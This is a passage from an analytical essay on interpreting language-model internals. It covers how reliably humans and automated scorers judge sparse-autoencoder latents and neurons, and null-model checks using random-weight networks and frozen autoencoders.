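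The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, added a possibility between the two. Some of these patterns may be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the world and the system that processes it. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, is neither an object in the scene nor a sign of a broken camera, but someone who knows how flare arises can use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner proposes that researchers find out how the system produces an unreadable pattern before they discard it as noise or treat it as a discovery about the world.

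These results apply to language models only by analogy. Ilyas and colleagues showed that information invisible to people can guide a classifier, but they didn't identify an internal unit that carries it. Text also leaves less room for invisible patterns, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. The method used by Ilyas and colleagues does carry over to language models. They measured whether a pattern was useful without asking anyone to describe it, and researchers need that sort of evidence to count the real units that annotators can't interpret.

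### What evidence could decide

Much of this disagreement is about facts that experiments can test. Whether human judgement can serve as a standard depends first on whether careful annotators who look at the same unit agree, and whether they can pick out new passages on which it will be active. If they often disagree, or if their answers change with how the examples are presented, there is no single human verdict for automated scores to approximate.

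The argument from coincidence depends on how much more often annotators find readable units in a trained network than in one with random weights, which has learned nothing. A large difference would support inferring a learned feature from a coherent pattern. If the difference is small, the coherence must come largely from the text or the method.

People who treat labels as hypotheses consider interventions the decisive test. An experimenter strengthens or removes a unit, then checks whether the model's output changes as the label predicts and whether the label predicts the change better than other units' labels do. Reading examples is a reasonable shortcut if good labels usually pass this test, but only a preliminary check if they often fail.

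Hewitt and colleagues' position raises the question of how much of a unit's activity the best available description leaves unexplained, and whether a longer description or a newly coined word would reduce that amount. A steady reduction would suggest that the original description was too short. Activity that remains unexplained after every attempt would look more like a concept that people lack, though it could also be noise.

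Telling noise from knowledge is a separate problem for the weights between units, where overlapping directions leave many connections that nobody can interpret. A researcher can test these connections by deleting them and checking whether the model's predictions on new text get worse. A loss of accuracy would mean that some of them hold information, while no loss would justify ignoring them.

Finally, a researcher can sometimes turn a regularity that fits no familiar concept into a prediction that might fail. Ilyas and colleagues did this with patterns they could not see. Their prediction would have failed if a classifier trained on the relabelled images had scored no better than chance.

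## How reliable human judgements of features are

A person's judgement of a unit can serve as a standard only if other people would agree with it and it holds for text the person hasn't seen. Researchers often rely on such judgements, but they have tested whether these conditions hold less than one might expect. In two of the best-known experiments on SAE latents, the researchers judged the latents themselves.

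### From word lists to a rubric

Tests of this kind began with the word lists produced by topic models, which are statistical methods that group words from a collection of documents by topic. In 2009 Chang and colleagues tested whether these groups meant anything to people by adding a word from outside the group and asking people to find it, a task called word intrusion. Most readers can spot the intruder in *violin, cello, tariff, flute, trumpet*, but they can only guess if a group has no recognisable theme. People do not have to put the theme into words, and the score expected from guessing is easy to calculate. Paulo and Belrose (2025) recount in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that other researchers later applied the idea to word embeddings. In a related task for image networks, people see two images and say which one strongly activates a given unit.

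Bricken and colleagues used ratings instead. Their annotator formed an interpretation of each unit and graded it on the 14-point rubric.

| What the annotator graded | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens agree with it | 0–5 |
| How well the unit's effects on the next token agree with it | 0–3 |
| If some effects disagree, whether a clear gap in size separates them from the rest | 0–1 |
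| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because a unit with full marks for its effects has no disagreeing effects to separate.

Adam Jermyn, one of Bricken's co-authors, helped write the rubric and did all the scoring. The team divided the activity of each neuron or latent into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and latents, two to three for each. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median interval for latents scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective.

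The gap between 0 and 12 is large, and Jermyn did not know which units were neurons. But latents are designed to be inactive on most tokens, so an experienced annotator might have guessed which units were which. Jermyn was the only annotator, so we don't know how much a second annotator's scores would have differed. Jermyn also graded each interpretation against the same examples that had suggested it. A high score therefore shows that the interpretation fits those examples, but not that it would predict the unit's activity on new text.

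### Finding the odd passage out

Paulo and Belrose adapted word intrusion to SAE latents. An annotator saw five 32-token passages, four that activated the latent and one intruder that did not, and had to pick the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The intruder came from passages that activate other latents. In the four genuine examples, marks showed where the latent was active, and in the intruder a similar number of marks fell on random tokens. All four genuine examples came from the same decile of the latent's activations, ranked by strength, and the annotator didn't know which decile.

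The latents came from SAEs for four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. Across 56 latents, people found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the highest deciles. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. A later version, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), covers 105 latents, with averages of 64% and 78%. People can evidently recognise what many latents respond to without reading or writing a description, but they fail with a substantial minority.

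Two people labelled a smaller set of 40 latents, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.85 over the 56 latents and 0.83 over the 105 latents. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, was a much poorer substitute for human judges and found the intruder only 27% of the time.

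People mostly scored higher than the language models. Paulo and Belrose see this as an encouraging sign that the models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people miss. But practice may explain part of the difference, because people could remember earlier prompts for the same latent, while the models started afresh on every prompt. Paulo and Belrose shuffled the latents to reduce this effect but could not remove it.

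The human annotators were Paulo and Belrose. Both are specialists who have looked at many latents and know what kinds of things latents respond to, so they may agree more often than two people from outside the field would. This possible difference matters more if "human judgement" is supposed to be independent of who is judging than if the aim is to find out whether a latent is intelligible to anyone.

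The task is also easier than it may sound. If a latent responds to one word, the four genuine examples all have that word marked, while the fifth has marks on arbitrary words. An annotator can spot the intruder without understanding the context. And because the intruder comes from another latent's examples, it will rarely be about the same subject. If a latent responds to reports of bad news, an annotator could easily tell those reports from a passage of computer code, but might not know whether the latent also responds to reports of good news. The 65% mostly measures how well people can separate a latent's examples from unrelated text.

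In the same experiment, human scores for the 105 latents had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing, an automated score that tests marked tokens, but only 0.48 with detection, an automated score that tests whole passages. Noise in the human scores must account for some of the shortfall from perfect correlation, but it affects both comparisons. Detection alone is therefore not a reliable automated substitute for human judgement.

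### What ten prompts can establish

Paulo and Belrose's annotators saw 10 to 20 prompts for most latents and as few as 8 for some. Suppose an annotator gets 6 out of 10 right. The latent's true score is the proportion the annotator would get right over a very large number of prompts, and a standard way to estimate its range is the Wilson interval. For a proportion *p* of correct answers out of *n*, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

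(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For an observed proportion of 60% in a sample of 10, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 31% to 83%. Paulo and Belrose sort latents into five intelligibility bands, each 20 points wide, and this interval overlaps four of them.

| Prompts | Correct | 95% interval for the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 23% to 88% |
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
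| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |

Ten prompts are still enough to rule out guessing, because someone who picked at random would get 6 or more right less than 1% of the time. So a small test can establish that a latent is readable to some degree, but it cannot rank a latent that scores 6 out of 10 against one that scores 8. The average over all the latents is much more precise than any single score. Even if the scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 56 latents has a standard error of only about 3 points.

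The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the agreement between annotators. Each of the 40 latents had only three to five prompts. Suppose that true scores are spread around 65% with a standard deviation of 25 points (a variance of 0.0625). With four prompts per latent, chance adds a variance of about 0.041 to each person's score. If two people with identical judgement saw different prompts, the expected correlation between their scores would be 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.041), or about 0.6. The observed correlation was 0.87, so the two annotators probably judged the same prompts. In that case, an unusually easy set of passages would have raised both their scores together. The 0.87 is then evidence that two specialists read the same examples in much the same way, but not that they would agree about the latent after seeing different examples.

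### What the examples hide

Annotators see only a tiny part of a unit's activity, so their verdict can depend on which examples they are shown. The best-known gap in what they see is weak activations. In the intruder task, accuracy was up to 20% lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, although it stayed well above chance. For the most intelligible latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the low activation deciles.

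Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a latent's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. They gave Llama 3.1 70B five passages that activated the same latent, four from one decile of activation strength and one from another, and asked it to find the odd one. If a latent only marked whether one property was present, weak and strong examples would look alike and the model could only guess, with 20% accuracy. When four passages came from the highest decile and one from the lowest, Llama found the odd one 51% of the time. When four came from a low decile and one from a high decile, its accuracy fell to about 13%, below chance. A latent that measured the degree of a single property should have produced a more symmetrical result. One possible reason for the asymmetry is that weak examples are so varied that a strong, typical example doesn't stand out among them. Whatever the reason,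 most of these latents can't be simple on-off markers with one meaning, and an annotator who sees only strong examples will miss that.

"Strong" activation can mean different things. Paulo and Belrose's deciles each contain the same number of examples, whereas Bricken and colleagues' intervals each cover the same range of activation. A latent might be active on 1,000 tokens, with 900 activations below 1, 90 between 1 and 5, and 10 between 5 and 10. Its top decile would contain 100 tokens, 90 of them with activations below 5, while the upper half of its range would contain only 10 tokens. An annotator could find a clear theme in those 10 tokens but not in the top decile, and so judge the latent's "strong" activations differently depending on the definition.

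Another gap is text on which the latent should activate but doesn't. If every passage that activates a latent is a harmful request, an annotator will naturally call it a latent for harmful requests, but those passages can't show how many harmful requests don't activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a test for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. Without describing the latent, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate it and had the model write ten new ones with the same property. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

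They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare passages with a latent's genuine examples without knowing where each passage came from. The annotators rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of other genuine examples. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated. The annotators usually could not tell from the text that a latent would fail to activate.

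A latent can have gaps like this when a more specific latent activates in its place on some cases. For example, sparsity training can leave a latent for mathematics inactive on algebra because a separate latent is active there, much like Grindrod's latent for women's names other than "Lily". Larger SAEs seem to have more of these gaps. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, whereas automated interpretability scores tend to improve as SAEs grow. Choosing an SAE by how readable its latents look could therefore mean getting latents that fail to activate on more of the text their labels describe.

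Only 82 of the 1,347 readable latents, about 6%, had poor sensitivity, so the problem doesn't undermine most labels. But Tian and colleagues could test only latents that were fairly common and that stayed active when they shortened the passages, which left 2,061 of the original 10,000. The 6% doesn't cover rare latents or those that depend on long contexts, which are probably harder to judge.

The choice of text can also change the label. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list this among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons, citing a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations of a neuron change with the dataset. Suppose a neuron is active on dates in legal contracts and on the scores of football matches. Its top examples would all be dates in a collection of contracts, and all be scores in a collection of sports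 reports. Two careful annotators, each given a different collection, would each find one clear theme and disagree completely. Both would have described their examples correctly, and more annotators would not help if they all read the same collection.

### How the verdict on neurons reversed

Studies in 2023 found almost no readable neurons in language models. Bricken and colleagues reported a median score of 0. Cammarata, who started Bills and colleagues' project at OpenAI, recalls that about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by that project's most generous measure. In October 2026, however, Cammarata reported from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that roughly 90% of its neuron *poles* had one main job, often with small related ones. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

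A pole is one of the two signs that a neuron's activation can take, as inneratom-ai (2026) explain in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The ReLU neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied are never negative. Many newer models use a different kind of neuron, whose activation *a* is the product of two factors:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The neuron's activation is *a* = SiLU(g·x)(u·x), where x is the input to the MLP, and g and u are lists of learned weights. The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative, so the first factor works as a gate. If g·x is 4, the first factor is 3.93, and the activation is 7.9 if u·x is 2 and −7.9 if u·x is −2. If g·x is −4, the first factor is only −0.07, so the activation is close to zero for either value of u·x. The neuron's output is *a* times a fixed vector w, so a large positive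 activation pushes the model in the direction of w, and a large negative one pushes it in the opposite direction.

There is a good case for judging a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because they have opposite effects, but doing so changes the count. A neuron that responds to Colorado when positive and to French verbs when negative responds to two unrelated things, but each of its poles responds to only one. If 90% of poles respond mainly to one thing and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons respond mainly to one thing at each pole, and those two things may be unrelated.

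| | Bricken and colleagues | Bills and colleagues | Cammarata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One-layer model with 512 neurons | GPT-2 | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit judged | Neuron | Neuron | Pole of a neuron |
| Method | One blinded annotator with a 14-point rubric | GPT-4 describes a neuron, then predicts its activity | Preliminary audits with newer tools |
| Result | Median score of 0 | About 1.7% interpretable | Roughly 90% have one main job |

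The models, the tools and the standard all changed between 2023 and 2026, and each could account for part of the reversal. The best evidence that the models matter comes from vision. When Cammarata and others first studied the image network InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has since trained versions with the same model size and training data, but with architectural changes that newer networks use to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The architecture must explain much of the difference if the standard of judgement stayed the same. It is harder to say whether the same holds for language models. The one-layer model of 2023 is so small that its neurons may have had to do more varied work than those in a model with 32 billion parameters.

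Better tools also change how people judge the same neuron, as with Cammarata's Titanic neuron, which was predicting the word "boat". Shone and Dunlap found a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B by looking at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron adds the token "John" both on questions about a password-cracking program, which is called John the Ripper, and on questions about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. An annotator who compared those passages would see no connection, and an automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

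Whether this neuron now counts as interpretable because of better tools or a new standard depends on what one thinks annotators were judging in 2023. Bricken and colleagues' rubric gave some points for a unit's effects, but in most annotation work a unit passes if the texts that activate it have something in common. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, explicitly makes that a secondary question. It characterises a neuron by its role in the model's computation, tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and groups its activations into "modes" with the same role. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that matters far more than the others. This standard is closer to what a feature is supposed to be, because it is based on how the model uses a unit.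 But it also means that the 2026 figures don't contradict the judgement that the texts which activate many neurons look unrelated to a reader.

A more flexible standard could also lead people to accept spurious explanations. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now attributes an InceptionV1 neuron's response to both cats and cars to a V shape they share. This may well be right, but almost any two things have something in common, and a persistent investigator, or an AI agent with a large budget, can usually find it. The explanation is worth believing if it correctly predicts that the neuron will respond to other V shapes and ignore cats and cars photographed from angles where no V is visible. Without such predictions, a rise in the share of neurons that people can interpret might partly reflect greater ingenuity in finding explanations.

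The figure of 90% depends on how strong an activation must be to count. The Titanic neuron also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump activates weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with Trump. An annotator who included every weak activation might record several related jobs for each neuron, while one who counted only strong activations would record one. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This criterion is also looser than having one main job, because a neuron with five related jobs would meet it. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important and included one because early readers felt lost without a rough number.

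Concentrating on strong activations has some justification. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. If an activation barely affects the model's predictions, an annotator who can't explain it has missed little. But the test excluded one of the model's experts, which are groups of neurons. Only a few experts process each token, and the excluded one processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the share of activations kept under the same rule rose from about 8% to about 18%.

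inneratom-ai also applied the limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. The number it had to keep for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because larger models have so many more neurons. Even if nearly all of them are readable one at a time, nobody can read 286,000 of them for every token. This leaves Cammarata's claim about single neurons untouched but limits what follows from it. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

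Shone and Dunlap's evidence is closer to a direct check, though it concerns a narrower question. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron adding one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also support the return to neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons are as sparse a basis for features as SAE latents, which removes one reason for preferring latents but doesn't show that people can interpret the neurons.

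In the *Media Monitor* summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University describes Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because a person can know what each neuron responds to without being able to explain how the neurons together produce an answer.

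A more specific objection concerns the choice of text. On 14 November 2026 a LessWrong user, testingthewaters (2026), asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which prompts and documents Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work, had used to get its results. Interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly, and that may happen on text unlike any in an ordinary collection. The user suggested testing neurons on gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and random sequences whose rules the model must work out from the prompt.

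Labels that change with the dataset are an old problem, and newer models still have it. A neuron might do one thing on web pages and another on an adversarial prompt. Tigges and colleagues' research agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive evidence for the descriptions the agents were using, but it also means that even a very large corpus doesn't show a neuron's full range.

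To find out how much of the reversal each change explains, researchers would need to vary one at a time. An annotator could use the 2023 rubric to score neurons from both the old one-layer model and Qwen3-32B, without knowing which model each neuron came from. Any difference would then come from the models. Scoring the same neurons with the 2026 tools and standard would show how much the verdicts on each set depend on the method. The existing figures of 1.7% and 90% measure different things, so they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the method.

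### A stricter test of human judgement

Vision research has a better method for collecting human judgements. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), Colin, Oliver and Serre trained SAEs on six image networks and tested the latents with 228 participants, about 40 for each network. To learn what a latent responds to, participants saw a synthetic picture, several photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing which areas mattered. They then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph.

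To score a click, Colin and colleagues ranked every pixel in the new photograph by how much it mattered to the latent, then found the rank of the pixel the participant clicked. They scaled this rank so that a pixel of average importance scores 50%, which they treat as chance, so a score of 86% doesn't mean that 86% of clicks were correct. Each network had 1,677 trials.

| Image network | Score |
|---|---|
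| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86% |
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3% |
| DINOv3 | 80% |
| CLIP | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.4% |
| DINOv2 | 71% |

This design avoids several weaknesses of the work on language models. It used many participants, who had to predict something about an image they had never seen instead of grading their own interpretation. Colin and colleagues also chose latents by how much each contributed to the network's classification of a sample of images, because a researcher who picks units for their readability, or at random, may learn little about the units the network depends on most.

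Colin and colleagues used identical procedures for all six networks, which also makes differences in score easier to attribute to the networks. They conclude that general-purpose networks such as DINOv2 and SigLIP are consistently less interpretable than those trained on labelled images. DINOv3 and ViT-S differ by only 0.3 points, however, so the evidence for "consistently" is weaker than the word suggests. They also found a correlation of 0.84 between a network's score and how closely it matches people in grouping objects into broad categories, though with only six networks this is suggestive at best. Neither a network's accuracy nor its agreement with people about fine visual similarities predicted how interpretable its latents were.

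A version for language models could show participants a latent's examples and ask them to point to the token in a new passage where it will be most active. In the vision study, participants knew that the feature was somewhere in the photograph. To catch the silent cases that Tian and colleagues found, some of the new passages would have to look just like the examples but not activate the latent, and participants would need the option of answering "nowhere".

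## Whether readable features appear where nothing was learned

A person can correctly say what a latent responds to even if the model never learned that pattern, because the pattern could come from the text or from the SAE. To find out how often this happens, researchers apply the same procedure to a null model, a system from which they have removed the learning, and count the readable latents it still produces.

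### What a null model measures

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 1,000 places with no signal produces about 50 apparent discoveries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis method produces an explanation when researchers run it on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

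Correcting for multiple tests would have removed the false evidence of emotion in the salmon. Other false discoveries are harder to remove because their effects are far above chance but no larger than in a random network, so a comparison with pure guessing can't detect them. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, can look just as plausible after an experimenter randomises the classifier's weights. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, can be highly accurate on randomised embeddings.

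For latents, the null model estimates how often a unit passes when there was nothing to learn. Suppose a share *s* of a trained network's latents reflects learning, and these pass a test of intelligibility with probability *a*. The rest pass with probability *b*. The overall pass rate is

sa + (1 − s)b

If the unlearned latents behave like those of a random network, the random network's pass rate is an estimate of *b*. Suppose 80% of latents pass in the random network and 88% in the trained one. Then s(a − b) = 0.08, and since *a* can't exceed 1, *s* is at least 0.4. The small gap is therefore compatible with a large share of learned latents. But passing is very weak evidence that any particular latent reflects learning. If *s* is 0.4 and *a* is 1, a latent that passes has a 45% chance of reflecting learning, compared with 40% before the test.

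So a high pass rate in a null model discredits the test, and leaves open how many of the trained network's features are real.

### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models. They used five variants of each of five model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

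| Variant | What the experimenters changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | They replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as each original matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions |
| Step 0 | They used the model's own weights from before training began |
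| Control | They kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector |

For each variant, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the running total that passes from layer to layer, using 100 million tokens of text. The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the activation had entries, with 32 active on each token. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent and was also the scorer in the fuzzing test, which uses marked tokens. The score is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

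In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection, which tests whole passages, gave similar results. The random networks scored relatively low in the smallest model, but the gap between them and the trained network narrowed as the models grew. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens or changing the dictionary's size or sparsity within a reasonable range made little difference. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the absence of a large gap. The individual latent scores that Heap and colleagues publish for the trained network have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so an average over 100 latents should be accurate to about 0.02.

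The control rules out the explanation that a language model can write a high-scoring description of any latent. The language model's descriptions of the control's latents helped it little, if at all, to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones. Unlike the random networks, the control has all the trained weights but lacks a fixed vector for each token, so whatever makes latents readable in the random networks seems to depend on those vectors.

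Heap and colleagues print the strongest examples for nine latents from the random networks, and each latent responds to a single token, such as "papers", "tasks" or "Stark". A reply in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* made this point about an earlier version of the paper. A latent that is active on one token is the easiest kind to describe and predict, so random networks can score well without containing anything complicated. The "Stark" latent is active on Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark, but the language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

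Some would say that even these latents are accurate. Heap and colleagues allow that a random network performs a basic computation that preserves the structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this computation faithfully. If a feature only has to be present in the activations, then "the token *Stark*" is a feature of the random network. But if the network must also use the feature to make good predictions, a random network has none, because its predictions are worthless with or without them.

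### How many tokens a latent responds to

Heap and colleagues expected a trained network to have more abstract latents than a random one, and looked for a number that would show it. They took each latent's strongest examples and added up its activation on each distinct token. If pₜ is the share of the total that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

A latent that is active only on the token "record" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08. Heap and colleagues report only values below 1, even for latents that respond to many tokens, so they appear to have rescaled the measure, and only comparisons between their values are meaningful.

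The networks do differ by this measure. In the trained network, entropy rises from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent things less closely tied to single words. In the random networks, it is generally lower and doesn't rise this way. Latents in the random networks with higher entropy, meaning that they respond to more tokens, also tend to have worse fuzzing scores. This trend is weaker in the trained network, which has some latents that respond to many different tokens and still fit their descriptions well.

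These five latents come from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The random ones are from the variant that kept its trained embeddings.

| Network and layer | What the printed examples have in common | Description by the language model | Entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 16 | The word "record" | A document, collection of data or achievement | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Random, 16 | The word "blind" | Various nouns, often to do with medicine or commerce | 0.151 | 0.665 |
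| Trained, 16 | Numbers in European addresses | Numbers used as identifiers in formal documents | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained, 28 | The company Procter & Gamble | Fragments of words | 0.423 | 0.713 |
| Control, 16 | Nothing obvious | Function words, punctuation and sometimes names | 0.583 | 0.472 |

The control has high entropy but no discernible meaning, so entropy is informative about abstractness only together with a good score. Entropy can also miss dependence on context. A latent that is active on "the" only in mathematical writing has an entropy of 0, although the network must use the context to produce it. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts in one large dictionary, and entropy would put them all in the same class as the random network's "record" latent.

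The language model that labeled the latents in the table also missed obvious patterns. Anyone who read the examples would label the "blind" latent and the Procter & Gamble latent correctly within seconds, but the model's labels missed both patterns and the latents got mediocre scores. Its label for the address latent mentioned the numbers but not the addresses, yet still scored 0.957. The fuzzing scores of Heap and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to what a careful person would find. Even so, a person might not be able to tell trained networks from random ones, because more accurate labels would raise the scores of both the random network's "blind" latent and the trained network's Procter & Gamble latent.

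Another measure distinguishes trained networks from random ones without using any descriptions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting point, and counts a latent as stable if the other SAEs contain one with nearly the same direction. On trained GPT-2, a large group of latents was stable over a wide range of thresholds for "nearly the same". On GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, although the latents could still get high detection scores. Stability and readability are evidently different properties, and here only stability depended on what the network had learned.

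### Why random networks look structured

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the readable latents in random networks, and don't decide between them. One is that text already has the kind of structure that SAEs look for, and a random network passes it on. Suppose that an input vector x is a sum of a few directions out of a large set:

x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the directions, and z is a long list of strengths that are mostly zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

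Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

The directions are now the columns of WD, but z hasn't changed. If z had a 1 in the place for "record", it still does, and an SAE trained on the output can find the new direction for "record" about as well as the old one. The network needs no training for this. It only has to treat the same token the same way each time, which the control prevents.

Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues checked the argument with small simulations. In one, they squeezed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the result through a small random network. The points lay along distinct arms both before and after. Fewer fell between the arms afterwards, which supports the other explanation, that random networks make their input look sparser. In a larger simulation, a random network made even featureless Gaussian noise easier for an SAE to rebuild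 from a few latents. Some of the sparsity that SAEs exploit may therefore come from the architecture.

If readable latents in random networks come from the text, they should be rarer when the interesting concepts don't correspond to anything simple in the input. There is some evidence of this from chess. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so a network can't get it by passing on single moves. The same reasoning suggests that a readable latent in a language model is better evidence of learning when it responds to a relation between distant parts of the text than when it responds to a word.

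### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Random weights remove what the language model learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and removed part of what the SAE learned. They made three crippled versions of the SAE, with random values in either the decoder, which holds the latents' directions, or the encoder, which determines when each latent is active:

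- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, each latent is active wherever the activation lies far enough along a random direction. Training can adjust the threshold and the decoder but can't change what the latent looks for.

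Korznikov and colleagues reasoned that if the usual tests detect meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three baselines. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and ran four tests on them. The reconstruction test measures the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE reproduces. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents and then used each description to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent, as half of them did. In the probing test, a simple classifier must identify a property of a text, such as its sentiment, from a single latent. The causal editing test uses the latents to change one fact without changing related facts. For example, an edit that moves Paris to Japan should not change the model's answer that Parisians speak French.

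The headline results compare full training with the best frozen version on each test. The frozen versions scored 0.79 on reconstruction, against 0.85 for full training, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single frozen version achieved all four scores. For BatchTopK, a common SAE design, the separate results were as follows.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
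|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with frozen ones 30 times on each of these tests, across two language models and three layers. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. The paper's claim that frozen SAEs "match" trained ones is therefore too strong, though the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if the tests measured what the SAE had learned.

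Some of the editing scores are also less impressive than they look. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE reproduced none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for a fully trained SAE of the same design. The editing score averages how well the intended fact is changed and how well the others are left unchanged. An SAE that has no effect fails the first part and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. A frozen SAE that scores 0.49 on this layer has therefore done no useful editing. The soft-frozen result of 0.73 on Gemma is well above that level and is harder to dismiss.

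### How much the frozen SAEs had learned

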